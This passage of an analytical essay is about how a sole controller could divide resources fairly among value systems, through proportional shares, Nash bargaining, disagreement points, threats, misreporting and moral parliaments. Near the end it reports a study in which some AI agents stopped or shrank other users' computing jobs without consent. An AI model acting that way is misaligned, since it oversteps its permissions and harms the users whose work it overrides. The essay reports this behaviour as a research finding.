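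Other rules can put a value system at a disadvantage when it is split into many similar theories. In an example from Lloyd, one option is best and another is worst under 98 theories, and the reverse is true under a 99th. The decision-maker has 1% credence in each of the 98 theories and 2% in the 99th. A rule of following the most likely theory would select the option that is worst under the other 98, which together have 98% of the credence.

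Shares exactly proportional to adherents or credence avoid both problems. A theory with 40% credence gets the same total if the controller later recognises two versions of it and gives each 20%. Plant counts this as an advantage of internal bargaining.

Even small departures from proportionality can again let a value system gain influence by being split into versions. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* describes a voting scheme in which 60% credence in utilitarianism beats 40% in deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules. If the designer splits deontology into two versions with 20% each, they win, even though both favor the same option as before. This can happen whenever influence grows more slowly than credence. If influence were the square root of credence, utilitarianism would have 0.77 and undivided deontology 0.63, but the two versions of deontology would have 0.89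 between them.

Proportional shares also depend on where the credences come from. Lloyd mentions evidence that investors often spread their savings evenly over whatever funds are on offer, so if four of the five funds hold bonds, these investors put four-fifths of their savings into bonds. A controller that spread its credence evenly over the views people had presented to it would make the same mistake, giving a type of view more credence just because people had presented more versions of it.

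There are several ways to limit splitting under equal weights, and all of them give something up:

- **A minimum membership.** If a system needed five members, B's eight could not split. But C would lose its share altogether, and a view with 90 members could still become 18 sects.
- **A list fixed at a past date.** Nobody could then split in order to gain, but accidents of history would count for a great deal. Protestantism, with its many denominations, might get far more than Catholicism.
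- **Shares that offshoots divide with their parent.** B's sects would have 33.3 units between them however many there were. But almost every outlook is an offshoot of another. Christianity began as a movement within Judaism, and it is hard to see why the two should have to divide one share for that reason.
- **Grouping by similarity.** Systems that are nearly the same would count as one group and divide its share, whatever their origins.

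Similarity is the most principled of these, since it addresses the reason sects seem to deserve less than separate systems. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) studies the same problem in a different setting, looking for ways to combine benchmark results without counting near-duplicates twice. It treats items that lie very close together as a class of clones and considers their combined weight. The paper shows that reasonable-looking conditions on the weights can conflict. Under some of them, two items can get very different weights even as the distance between them shrinks to zero. A controller using such weights could give very different shares to two almost identical creeds.

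Grouping also creates new ways to game the rule. Suppose the controller groups any two systems whose values are close enough, and A, B and C are far apart, so each gets a third. Someone then registers a view halfway between A and B that is close enough to both. A, B and the new view now form one group, and C's share rises from a third to a half. C's members would gain by paying somebody to found a compromise between their rivals. Other rules have a related problem. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) proves that any clone-robust rule based on which items are close neighbours will sometimes lower one item's weight when another item disappears.

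The controller would also have to decide which value systems count as similar. Grouping them by doctrine would make worshippers of rival gods divide a single share, even though each group might place no value on the other's preferred future. Comparing the futures that the systems recommend would make more sense, with two systems grouped only if the followers of each would be nearly satisfied with the future the other recommends. But sects that knew of this test could each insist on some detail that the others rejected in order to get separate shares, and after a generation or two their members might sincerely believe in that detail.

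### Guaranteed minimum shares

The controller can avoid much of this for satiable values by asking what it would take to satisfy them. Bostrom and colleagues propose a standard called epsilon-magnanimity, after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. A future meets it if a wide range of satiable values are fulfilled once doing so takes only a minute fraction of all resources. The values must have at least a little support, and other people must have little objection to them apart from the resources they use. A basic income for everyone, community projects, works of art, and relief for wild animals could all qualify.

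Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a planner who cares mostly about what human consumers want and only a little about animals. In a poor economy, this planner allows factory farming because it makes meat cheaper. As the economy grows, the cost of protecting animals matters less, and eventually the planner discourages factory farming. A planner who cared nothing for animals would never discourage it. They conclude that in a very rich world, ensuring that generosity isn't zero matters more than raising its average level.

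They give three reasons for the standard. First, many people alive now would prefer such a future, especially those whose modest wants currently go unmet for lack of resources. Second, for anyone unsure which values are right, it is a precaution that takes few resources. Third, people who want to be charitable, or at least not to be "a complete jerk", have reason to provide for it. They add that such a future could come about either because many parties with different values shape it or because one very powerful party is generous enough, as a sole controller would have to be.

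In the running example, the controller would give A its 10 units and divide the other 90 between B and C. Ten units is a sizable share, but satisfying most real wants should take far less. A's members would gain nothing by splitting into sects, since satisfying their wants would take the same total resources. B and C would still gain by splitting, because their values are linear.

The guarantee works less well if it promises each system a fixed fraction of resources. With a minimum of 0.01% each, 10,000 systems would use up everything, and a system could again gain by splitting into several. If the guarantee is instead based on needs, people have a reason to overstate them. Rivals might also exploit the condition about objections by inventing moral objections to a value system so that the controller would refuse to fund it.

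Shulman and Bostrom show how small a guarantee might be enough. They compare their compromise between humans and very efficient digital minds, which they call super-beneficiaries, with the two extremes:

| Share for humans | Share for super-beneficiaries | How good a total utilitarian would find it | How good ordinary humans would find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Far below the best | The best option |
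| 0% | 100% | The best option | Disastrous |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | About 99.99% as good as the best | Perhaps 90% as good as the best, or more |

Even 0.01% of the reachable stars would give each person alive today between 12,000 and 1.2 million. The 90% figure is a guess, but a plausible one, since someone with ordinary wants might hardly notice the difference between a million stars and ten billion. A human with linear values would care about that difference a great deal, and would get only 0.01% of what humans could have had.

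Shulman and Bostrom think both sides should accept a lower chance of total victory in return for a higher chance of the compromise. The compromise would hedge against moral error, reflect the fact that people hold different values, and make conflict less attractive. They would also include measures against creating lives of superhuman misery, since humanity can thrive without such lives and total utilitarians want to prevent them as much as anyone does.

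### Near space for ordinary wants

People with different value systems may also want different kinds of resources. *Stratified Utopia*, an online essay, proposes giving nearby space to what it calls mundane values and distant space to exotic ones. Mundane values include wanting to raise children, go to parties and be admired by one's peers. They are satiable, give extra weight to the near future, and often concern particular places and physical things. Exotic values, such as maximising total well-being, are linear in resources and give the far future as much weight as the near future.

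The essay describes space as a series of shells around the Earth. The innermost holds something like the present world without extreme poverty or factory farming. Farther out, people live for centuries, then have whatever bodies they like, then live in simulations. The outermost shells hold matter arranged to produce as much value as possible by some theory, perhaps with nobody we would recognise as a person. People with modest wants don't mind that the inner shells are a tiny part of the total, and patient people don't mind that probes need billions of years to reach the outer ones.

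This can be much better for both sides than dividing every kind of resource in half. Lloyd's property-rights paper gives a similar case involving time instead of distance. Two theories have equal credence, and their agents have 100 units to spend now and 100 later. One theory has its best opportunities now and the other has them later. If each agent spends half the units in each period, each theory scores 750. If the first theory's agent spends all 100 units now and the second's spends all 100 later, each theory scores 1,100.

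*Stratified Utopia* argues that dividing the universe between value systems by distance has an advantage over dividing it by time, because a border in space doesn't expire. Suppose the whole universe were used to satisfy ordinary wants for a million years and linear values afterwards. People's children and grandchildren would live well, but someone would eventually convert their descendants, and every place they loved, into something else.

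*Stratified Utopia* argues that a division can be fair even if one side takes 99% of the stars. If each side gets about 99% of what it wants, neither has made an unreasonable sacrifice. The essay compares measuring fairness in stars to old theories that a thing's value depends on the gold, land or labour in it. This argument is convincing as long as people with ordinary wants really have no use for more stars. But if very long lives take galaxies to sustain, as *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* argued, even the wish not to die might eventually require distant space. *Stratified Utopia* accepts that reflection could change mundane values in this direction. People who gave up the distant galaxies before reflecting would then have made a bad deal.

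In the running example, division by location also leaves B and C competing for the distant space, and the controller still has to decide how much of the 90 units each gets.

The essay proposes that no one should have to mourn the loss of anything in the best future, but some value systems make this impossible, however far apart their holders live. Suppose one person thinks that wild nature contains so much suffering that it should not exist, and another thinks that life in an environment managed entirely by AI is torture for everybody in it. Each would regard the other's utopia as worse than empty space. The essay's plan includes firewalls that stop information from the outer shells reaching the inner ones, but these don't satisfy someone who wants what happens in the outer shells to stop.

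Sometimes a trade is still possible. People who worry about suffering in nature usually care about the total amount, so they might tolerate a wild Earth in return for a say in the use of many distant galaxies. But nothing far away could compensate someone who cared only about whether there was any suffering on Earth.

Sacred places raise the same problem among people with ordinary values. Some people would mourn if the Third Temple never stood on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if anyone demolished the al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it. A perfect replica in another galaxy would satisfy neither group. The controller would have to refuse one group or find something else that group wanted enough to give up its claim.

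## Simulating a bargain among value systems

A controller could look for trades like these itself, rather than handing out shares and waiting for trustees to negotiate. It would estimate how good each possible use of resources is by each value system's standards, work out what deal independent, well-informed parties would have reached, and carry out that deal as one joint plan.

There are usually many deals that every party prefers to no deal, so the controller needs a theory of which one they would settle on. Bargaining theory, a branch of economics, offers several, and the best known is the Nash bargaining solution.

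### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash set out conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, list four:

- The settlement is efficient.
- Parties in identical positions gain equally.
- Taking away options that the parties would not have chosen makes no difference.
- Changing the scale on which one party measures its values makes no difference either.

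Only one rule meets all four. It selects the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains, where a party's gain is its score minus its score at the disagreement point. If any party gains nothing, the product is zero, so the rule gives every party a gain whenever all of them can gain at once.

The controller can weight the parties by maximising the product of (uᵢ − dᵢ)^wᵢ over all parties, where uᵢ is party i's score, dᵢ is its score at the disagreement point, and wᵢ is its weight. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply this formula to a single person who is unsure about morality, weighting each moral theory by her credence in it. A controller could also weight the parties by credence, by number of adherents, or equally.

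The formula doesn't need a common scale for comparing one value system's gains with another's. Suppose B's followers start scoring every outcome out of 1,000 instead of 100. With equal weights, the product for every outcome becomes ten times larger, so the same outcome is still best. If the controller added the scores instead, B would count ten times as much. Lloyd's problem of how to compare total happiness with average happiness therefore doesn't arise.

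Each value system must be able to compare its own gains against one another, including gains that are only probable. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that every moral theory ranks gambles by their expected value, but admit that some don't. For example, a theory might judge a gamble only by its worst possible result. They don't know how to fit such theories into a bargain, though they note that maximising expected choiceworthiness has the same difficulty.

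### The running example

Suppose first that a failure to agree would leave all three views with nothing, so every disagreement score is 0. With equal weights, A gets 10 units and the other 90 go to the mixed use. A scores 100, and B and C score 63 each. A gets its tenth unit because that unit raises its score by 11%, from 90 to 100, and lowers B's and C's scores by only about 1% each. An eleventh unit would not raise A's score.

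With weights proportional to head count (90, 8 and 2), A still gets 10 units. If *m* of the remaining units go to mixed use and the rest to B's own use, B scores 90 − 0.3*m* and C scores 0.7*m*. The weighted product is highest when *m* is 60, which gives B 72 and C 42. At that point, moving one more unit into mixed use would lower B's score by about 0.4% and raise C's by about 1.7%. C's percentage gain is four times B's percentage loss, but B has four times C's weight, so the two effects cancel.

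| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash bargain, equal weights | 100 | 63 | 63 |
| Nash bargain, weighted by head count | 100 | 72 | 42 |
| Sum of scores, equal weights | 100 | 63 | 63 |
| Sum of scores, weighted by head count | 100 | 90 | 0 |

In the last row, the controller maximises the sum of the scores, weighted by head count. Each unit in B's own use adds 0.08 to this total and each unit in mixed use adds only 0.07, so C gets nothing. The result is also unstable, because C gets nothing while its weight is below three-sevenths of B's and its score jumps to 63 once its weight passes that point. Under the Nash formula, C's score rises smoothly with its weight.

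A gets only 10 units even though it has 90% of the weight, because in a bargain, whatever a satiable view can't use goes to other views. Small satiable views also do well, since in this example a satiable view gets all it needs if its share of the total weight is at least as large as the share of resources it needs. A view held by one person in a billion would be fully satisfied if it needed no more than a billionth of the resources.

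Some economists reject Nash's third condition, arguing that the best outcome a party could have hoped for should affect what it settles for, even if nobody would have chosen that outcome. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rule that gives each party the same fraction of its greatest possible gain. In the running example, this rule gives all three views about 65. A drops from 100 to 65 so that B and C can each rise by about 2 points. This is a poor trade, and it would be worse in reality, where satisfying most people takes a far smaller part of the total.

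As with proportional shares, a value system gains nothing by splitting into identical sects if the sects divide its original weight between them. If each sect got a full weight, B would gain by splitting, but less than it did under equal shares per value system. Splitting into three sects would raise B's score from 63 to 67.5 and lower C's to 52.5.

### Bargains compared with weighted sums

The main alternative to a bargain is for the controller to put the value systems' scores on a common scale and then add them. The controller could rescale each system's scores so that the gap between its best and worst options is the same for all systems, as with the percentages in the running example, or so that the standard deviations are equal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare the Nash solution with this kind of normalised sum, which is a version of maximising expected choiceworthiness.

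The Nash solution favours compromise more strongly. In one of their cases, two theories each have a favourite option, worth 1 by that theory's standards and 0 by the other's, and a third option is worth 0.7 to both. The Nash solution picks the third option whenever the credence in each theory is between 0.3 and 0.7. If there is no third option, it divides resources in proportion to credence. So without a mixed use, the head-count-weighted bargain would give B 72 of the 90 units and C 18.

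Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that this preference for compromise is as attractive as it looks. Someone torn between fighting poverty and helping animals may feel drawn to split a donation between them. The Nash solution supports the split, but it equally supports tossing a coin and giving everything to the winner, because the two options have the same expected value under each theory. Few people who want to split the money would be equally happy with the coin toss. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take this as evidence that the Nash solution gives the wrong reason for splitting.

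Their second criticism is that the result depends on how many decisions the parties bargain over at once. In one example, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in two moral theories. A utilitarian theory slightly favours killing the one person and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. A common-sense theory strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours helping homeless people.

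If Jenny handles the choices separately, the Nash solution is to toss a fair coin for each choice. With the paper's numbers, which range from −10 to +10 for each theory, this has an expected value of 0 on both theories. If she handles the choices together, she follows each theory on the choice that matters more under it. She lets the two die and funds the extinction work, a combination worth +9 on both theories.

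Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a serious defect, because nobody can consider all the decisions of a lifetime together, and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. Normalised sums avoid the problem if the theories treat the choices as separate matters. The objection is weaker for a sole controller, which decides about everything at once and may have a superintelligent adviser to do the calculation. It is still a reason not to allocate resources one region at a time. If the controller held separate bargains over the Earth and the distant galaxies, people attached to the Earth and people with linear values might each get half of both.

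Both methods can also give a different answer when somebody adds an option that nobody would choose. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Abdullah, who has to pick one of these grant applications:

| Project | Value if all sentient animals count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
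| Injecting rats with random chemicals to study migraine | −50 | 0 |

The last project is clearly not a serious option, but adding it to the list can change which of the others wins. Suppose Abdullah has equal credence in the two theories and scales each from 0 for its worst option to 1 for its best. Among the first three projects, eradicating the disease has the highest total, at 1.4 against 1 for each of the others. When the rat experiments are added, the other projects' scores under the first theory become almost equal, and cash wins by 1.86 to 1.83.

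The Nash solution changes in the same way if the disagreement point is the worst available result for each theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest fixing both methods by using only efficient options to set the scale or the disagreement point. They rate the two methods about equal in this respect.

They think the best case for bargaining is that it resists fanaticism better than maximising expected choiceworthiness does. Fanaticism is when a theory with tiny credence but enormous stakes dominates a decision. Even under bargaining, though, a theory with 1% credence can win outright if failure to agree would be disastrous according to the other theory but no great loss according to the 1% theory.

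They tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. This conclusion concerns one person trying to act well under uncertainty. For a controller that wants to be fair to people who disagree, it matters more whether a large group can leave a small one with nothing, as B does to C under the weighted sum.

### What happens if there is no agreement

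The hardest part of simulating a bargain is setting the disagreement point, which is the outcome if the parties fail to agree. In a real negotiation, that outcome depends on what the parties would actually do, but a controller that only imagines the negotiation has no such fact to rely on and must choose the disagreement point on other grounds. The choice matters because a party with little to gain from agreement can hold out for more.

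Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates for what happens if the parties fail to agree. One is the worst available outcome for each party, which in the running example means 0 for everyone. Another is doing nothing. A third is a random dictatorship, in which a lottery picks one party and that party's favourite option is carried out. They note that this lottery is not well defined if a party has several equally good favourites. A has several, because it doesn't matter to A what happens to the 90 units it can't use.

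A controller might also ask what would have happened if it had never gained control. In a multipolar world, with several centres of power, the parties might have fought or blocked each other. If conflict would have left A and B with scores of 50 each and C with 0, the bargain with equal weights gives A 100, B 70 and C about 47.

| Disagreement point | Fallback scores (A, B, C) | Result with equal weights (A, B, C) |
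|---|---|---|
| Nothing for anyone | 0, 0, 0 | 100, 63, 63 |
| Random dictatorship with equal chances, A's spare units unused | 33, 33, 33 | 100, 63, 63 |
| Conflict that B would survive and C would not | 50, 50, 0 | 100, 70, 47 |

C loses 16 points only because it would have lost a hypothetical war. Its weight and what it wants are unchanged. The strength of a party's position matters mostly if that party always wants more. A's fallback score makes no difference here, because A gets all it wants in every case.

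Shulman and Bostrom warn that weights based on bargaining power come close to "might makes right". They add that such a bargain gives no guidance to parties who want to help the vulnerable regardless of how much power the vulnerable have. Beings that can't fight, trade or refuse to cooperate have nothing to bargain with. These include farm animals and digital minds that somebody else can switch off.

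One reply is that the powerful may care about the weak. If B's followers value animal welfare, a good deal for B is good for animals too. But the animals' treatment then still depends on how many powerful people happen to care about them, which was the original objection.

The controller could instead choose a disagreement point that ignores power. Since it already controls everything, nobody else has a fallback, so the zero point describes the situation accurately. This answers the objection for recognised parties, but it doesn't protect a being that nobody counts as a party. The controller could also give every party an equal say by using a normalised sum, which ignores fallback positions.

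Shulman and Bostrom also criticize equal-say methods, which might give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind. These methods also leave out emotion and the other signs people use to judge how strongly someone wants something. Powerful parties with good alternatives may refuse to cooperate on such terms.

This last point depends on timing. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two nations deciding whether to build one powerful AI system together. If either finds the terms unattractive, they will build separate systems and race each other, leaving less time to make the systems safe. A group that hopes to avoid such a race would have to promise each rival at least what that rival expects to get by competing. A controller that is already secure doesn't need anyone's cooperation, so it has a reason to copy the results of a power struggle only if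 it made such a promise earlier or thinks that keeping such promises in general makes races less likely.

Copying a multipolar outcome also rewards strength. If B's followers expect the controller to estimate how they would have done in a war, they have a reason to arm beforehand.

### Threats

A party can improve its bargaining position by making failure to reach a deal worse for somebody else. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of Bob, who cares about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. If Alice can credibly commit to mistreating many animals unless Bob hands over resources, Bob loses whether or not he gives in, so unlike someone making an ordinary trade, he would prefer that the other party didn't exist.

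The formula treats threats the same as any other source of bargaining power. Suppose C could create something that B considers as bad as 100 units of B's preferred use would be good. B's fallback score would then be −100, while A's and C's would stay at 0. With equal weights, B's result falls from 63 to 55 and C's rises from 63 to about 66, although C has given nobody anything and doesn't have to carry out the threat.

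Real threats are worse than this, because people sometimes carry them out. Forethought argues that executed threats could destroy much of the value of a future in which many groups bargain, especially on views that weigh bad things more heavily than good ones. On such views, the harm from executed threats might outweigh most of what went well, even if they used only a small fraction of resources. People with scruples are less likely to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to unscrupulous people. Forethought isn't sure that all sides would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

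One of the main advantages of a simulated bargain over a real one is that it can leave out threats. No party in the simulation can hurt anyone, so the controller loses nothing by ignoring the harm they might have done. Including threats would reward people for having a reputation for vindictiveness and give them a reason to acquire one beforehand.

It is hard to define what counts as a threat. C may fairly refuse to put its resources into a mixed use that it dislikes, but it may not fairly do something useless to itself because B would hate it. A workable test is to set each party's fallback at what it would get if the others pursued their own aims and ignored it. Setting each fallback at the party's worst possible outcome fails this test badly, because it builds the most spiteful option into every fallback score. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest looking only at efficient options, which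 removes outcomes that harm one party and benefit nobody, but doesn't remove harm that somebody sincerely wants. If one group values cruelty for its own sake, the controller has to decide whether to count that value.

### Misreporting

So far the controller has known what everyone values. If it has to ask, the parties can gain by lying. Suppose B claims that the mixed use is worth only 35% as much to it as its own preferred use, when the true figure is 70%. With equal weights and fallback scores of 0, the controller puts about 69 units into mixed use and 21 into B's preferred use. It believes that B scores 45, but by B's real values the score is about 69. If B had told the truth, B and C would each have scored 63. C instead scores about 48.

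The lie works because the formula compensates a party that seems to gain little from a compromise. A bigger lie helps B slightly more, up to a point. If B claims a figure below 30%, the mixed use no longer seems worthwhile, so the controller gives B and C 45 units each for their own uses, and both end up with 45.

The same thing happens if both sides tell the first lie. When B and C each claim 35%, the controller sees no good compromise and separates them, so each gets 45 instead of the 63 they would have had by being honest, a loss of more than a quarter. Yet each has a reason to lie if the other is honest. Many otherwise attractive rules besides the Nash formula share this problem, since impossibility theorems show that they can't be strategyproof.

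Parties can also misreport what they would get without a deal. If the controller bases the disagreement point on an estimate of how a conflict would turn out, B has an incentive to seem stronger than it is. Setting the disagreement point at zero removes this incentive, but parties can still lie about how much they value the mixed use.

A controller with very capable AI might not need to ask people what they value. It could infer their values from what they had done and written before they knew about the rule, or from detailed models of their minds. People might then try to change values instead of lying about them. B's leaders could raise the next generation to despise compromise with C. Those children would score only about 45 by their own standards, because they really would get little from the mixed use, but the original followers of B would give the result the same score as the successful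 liar did.

### When the bargain takes place

Even honest parties may get very different results depending on when they bargain, if they hold both satiable and linear values. Forethought points out that if they bargain while poor, meeting their satiable wants may give them most of what they want. Once they are very rich, meeting those wants no longer counts as a gain, so they bargain only over their linear values.

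Suppose A's members also have a weak linear preference for more resources. Each unit beyond their first 10 adds 0.1 to their score, compared with 10 for each of the first 10 units. This doesn't change the outcome of a bargain that starts from nothing, with equal weights. A still gets 10 units, while B and C share 90 in mixed use and score 63 each.

Now suppose A already has its 10 units when the bargain begins, so its fallback is a score of 100. It can gain only from the faint want. The formula ignores scale, so it counts this want as much as anything B or C cares about, and A gets a third of the remaining 90 units. A's score rises by 3 points, while B's and C's scores each drop from 63 to 42. The effect is far worse with head-count weights. A gets 81 of the 90 units, B's score falls from 72 to about 7, and C's falls from 42 to about 4.

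The lack of a common scale keeps parties from exaggerating, but here it also prevents the controller from noticing that A hardly cares. One remedy is to hold a single bargain over everything, including what people need for an ordinary good life, and to set the fallback at what they would have without any of it. The controller shouldn't first hand out a generous minimum and then hold a bargain over the rest without counting that minimum as a gain.

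There is also a reason to wait, because reflection can show that claims conflict less than they seem to. London and Mohseni describe an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. More for one seems to mean less for the other. After some thought, the arborist realises that she mainly wants the seeds, and the baker that he mainly wants the rind for its zest, so each can have nearly everything they wanted.

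London and Mohseni prove a general version of this for two parties in symmetrical positions. Both can expect to do better in a Nash bargain if they first work out their values in more detail, provided there is some chance they will find that they care about different parts of what they are dividing. In the extreme case, where each cares only about a part the other has no use for, both payoffs double. The theorem assumes that the parties don't expect reflection to make any given option look better or worse on average.

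This suggests that a controller should find out exactly what people want from a galaxy before dividing any. But more reflection could make more people's values linear, as Forethought suggests, and linear values are harder to reconcile. It seems best to let people refine their values for as long as they like, and to keep measuring their gains from the original starting point.

Parties can disagree about facts as well as values. Critch shows that a machine acting efficiently for parties with different beliefs must judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs. As evidence comes in, it must also give more priority to whichever party better predicted it. Maximizing a sum of the parties' scores with fixed weights doesn't do this, so both parties may prefer a different plan.

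For example, suppose B's followers are 80% sure that a distant region is empty, and C's are 80% sure that another civilisation already lives there. They start with equal weights. If the region turns out to be empty, B's weight becomes four times C's, and a weighted sum gives B all 90 units. If it is inhabited, C gets them. Each side expects an average score of 72 from this bet, which is more than the certain 63 from mixed use, so both would accept it in advance.

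One of them will end up with nothing because its followers were wrong about astronomy. This is efficient in Critch's sense, but an odd way to decide how much a value system should count. The controller could avoid the bet by using its own best estimate of the facts for everyone, though parties who trust their own estimates more would see that as a loss. Forethought expects superintelligent advisers to reduce people's disagreements about what will happen, which should make Critch's result matter less.

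### Evidence from current AI systems

AI systems can already carry out small versions of the task. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, treat the Nash product as one way to define the ideal decision when an AI system's actions affect several people. Working out that decision is often too slow, so they propose faster approximations, including virtual bargaining, in which a model simulates a negotiation among the affected people and does what they would have agreed to.

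The study tested DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on 240 short stories about an AI agent that could break a rule. In the 120 hard cases, a minor breach would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. In one, an assistant needs a single data point from an unreachable colleague's restricted folder to secure $1 million for a research group. In the 120 easy cases, the breach would do more harm and bring a smaller benefit to only one side.

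Each model received four kinds of instruction: to answer yes or no immediately, to apply the most obvious rules, to simulate a negotiation, or to choose between rules and negotiation based on how unusual the case was and how much was at stake. On the easy cases, accuracy was nearly perfect under all four. On the hard cases, rule-following did badly, while simulated negotiation stayed nearly perfect but produced the longest answers. Letting the model choose gave intermediate accuracy and length.

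These results show that models can recognise a deal that everybody would accept, but they give much less evidence about whether models can find a fair one. Levine and colleagues defined the correct answer as the one that brought mutual benefit, and the negotiation prompt told models to look for that. The correct answer was yes in every hard case and no in every easy case. No model had to do the hard parts of a controller's bargain, which are dividing resources, choosing a disagreement point and dealing with a party that lies.

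A controller must also decide whether to have one system calculate the deal for everyone or give each party its own AI negotiator. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving all users with separate agents, one per user, that could message each other. In each of its 77 scenarios, several users together wanted more of a shared resource than was available. The study covered five recent models, though not every model in every setting.

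The coordinator generally did better. In each of 25 scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The score was the total value of the completed jobs as a percentage of the highest possible total.

| Setting and measure | Model | Coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value achieved | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget: value achieved | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
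| Software release: value achieved | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Software release: value achieved | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls: urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 70% |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls: same measure | GPT-5.6-sol | 93% | 57% |

In a fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

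The teams often failed for reasons unrelated to conflicting values. In the computing task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the group bookings, the relevant request was nearly always sent to the agent that made the booking, but it reached that agent's working context before the agent committed in only 47% to 67% of cases. In the clinic, teams of Opus 5 agents did better without direct messages (81%) than with them (70%).

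In the computing task, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores than other runs of the same scenario. A controller that judged simulated negotiations by total value alone might therefore favour the pushier negotiators.

Better procedures removed much of the gap and sometimes reversed it. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent told to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users beat the coordinator in the computing task. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised teams of Opus 5 agents from 71% to 95%, above the 84% the coordinator achieved without those instructions. So separate negotiators can work if somebody gives them a good procedure, but a controller can't assume that they will reach the deal bargaining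 theory predicts just by talking.

A different risk is that a single coordinator might calculate a bargain that favours the controller, who gave it the task. This could happen because, as Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, developers have implicitly optimised most current systems to serve one dominant user, whose instructions are the only source of authority. Separate negotiators could at least check the result, since each would have a reason to look for errors that hurt its own side.

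## Moral parliaments

In a moral parliament, delegates for different moral views negotiate and vote, and the controller carries out what they decide. Each view gets seats in proportion to some weight. This procedure replaces the formula that a simulated bargain uses to get from what the parties want to a settlement.

The moral parliament began as advice for one person who doesn't know which moral theory is correct. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, described an approach he had worked out with Toby Ord, in which the person imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to the probability that it is true. In his example, a person has 10% credence in total utilitarianism and 90% in egoism, the view that people should serve their own interests. The utilitarian delegates give way on most issues in return for support on the few that matter most to them, so the person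 lives mostly selfishly but might donate some income to research on existential risks.

With 90 of the 100 seats, however, the egoists could win every vote without conceding anything. Bostrom therefore proposed letting the delegates believe that a lottery settles each vote, with each action's chance equal to its share of the votes, although the action with the most votes actually always wins. He offered this as a metaphor that seemed roughly right, and admitted that it left many questions open.

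### Proportional chances voting

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, turned the parliament metaphor into a procedure. In the simplest version, 100 delegates, one for each percentage point of credence, consider a motion with a list of options. They can trade votes on this motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. Each delegate then casts one vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, a rule Newberry and Ord call proportional chances voting.

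Under majority rule, 51 of 100 delegates can ignore the other 49. Under proportional chances voting, any ten of them can guarantee their favourite option a 10% chance, however the rest vote. That guarantee also gives a large bloc a reason to compromise. Suppose a bloc of 90 and a minority of ten each value their own favourite at 100 and the other's at 0. If everyone votes for their favourite, the expected value is 90 for the large bloc and 10 for the minority. Both do better if they all vote for a compromise that the bloc values above 90 and the minority values above 10.

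The procedure resembles a random dictatorship. Newberry and Ord avoid that term because the delegates bargain first, so the winning ballot may well be for a compromise.

A lottery can also select an option that almost everyone rejects. To prevent this, Newberry and Ord keep Bostrom's trick. They say it preserves the incentive to compromise and still resists the tyranny of the majority, but this is only true for minorities that have something to trade. Suppose 60 delegates want to forbid the creation of suffering minds everywhere, 40 want to allow it, and neither side will compromise. A real lottery would give the minority a 40% chance of winning, but under the trick they always lose.

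Newberry and Ord illustrate the procedure with Kira, who is choosing dinner and is unsure which of four moral views is right:

| View | Delegates | Permissible dinners |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40 | Pork pie |
| The welfare of pigs matters too, but not that of clams | 30 | Linguine with clams |
| The welfare of all animals matters | 10 | Lentil curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20 | Linguine or curry |

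If Kira follows the most likely theory, she orders the pork pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would most plausibly settle on the curry, which few delegates rank first but none strongly oppose.

That verdict is less secure than it looks. The ten delegates who care about clams have strong reason to talk the others out of the linguine, but they have little to offer if dinner is the only motion. The others barely mind curry, so a 10% chance of it is not much of a threat to them. The curry becomes much more likely if the parliament is also considering other motions on which the ten can make concessions.

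### Whose views the seats represent

Kira's parliament represents one agent's uncertainty, so her credences determine how many seats each moral theory gets. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) proposes something similar for steering an AI agent, and contrasts it with ordinary parliaments, where seats depend on how many people hold each ideology. In its example, utilitarianism gets 40% of the delegates because people think it has a 40% chance of being correct, not because 40% of people are utilitarians.

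A controller could set up either kind of parliament. As with shares, weighting by credence suits a controller that doubts its own moral views, and weighting by head count suits one that wants to know what people might agree to. Forethought makes a related distinction between a process designed to give everyone what they want and one that is best at combining everyone's guesses about which decision is right.

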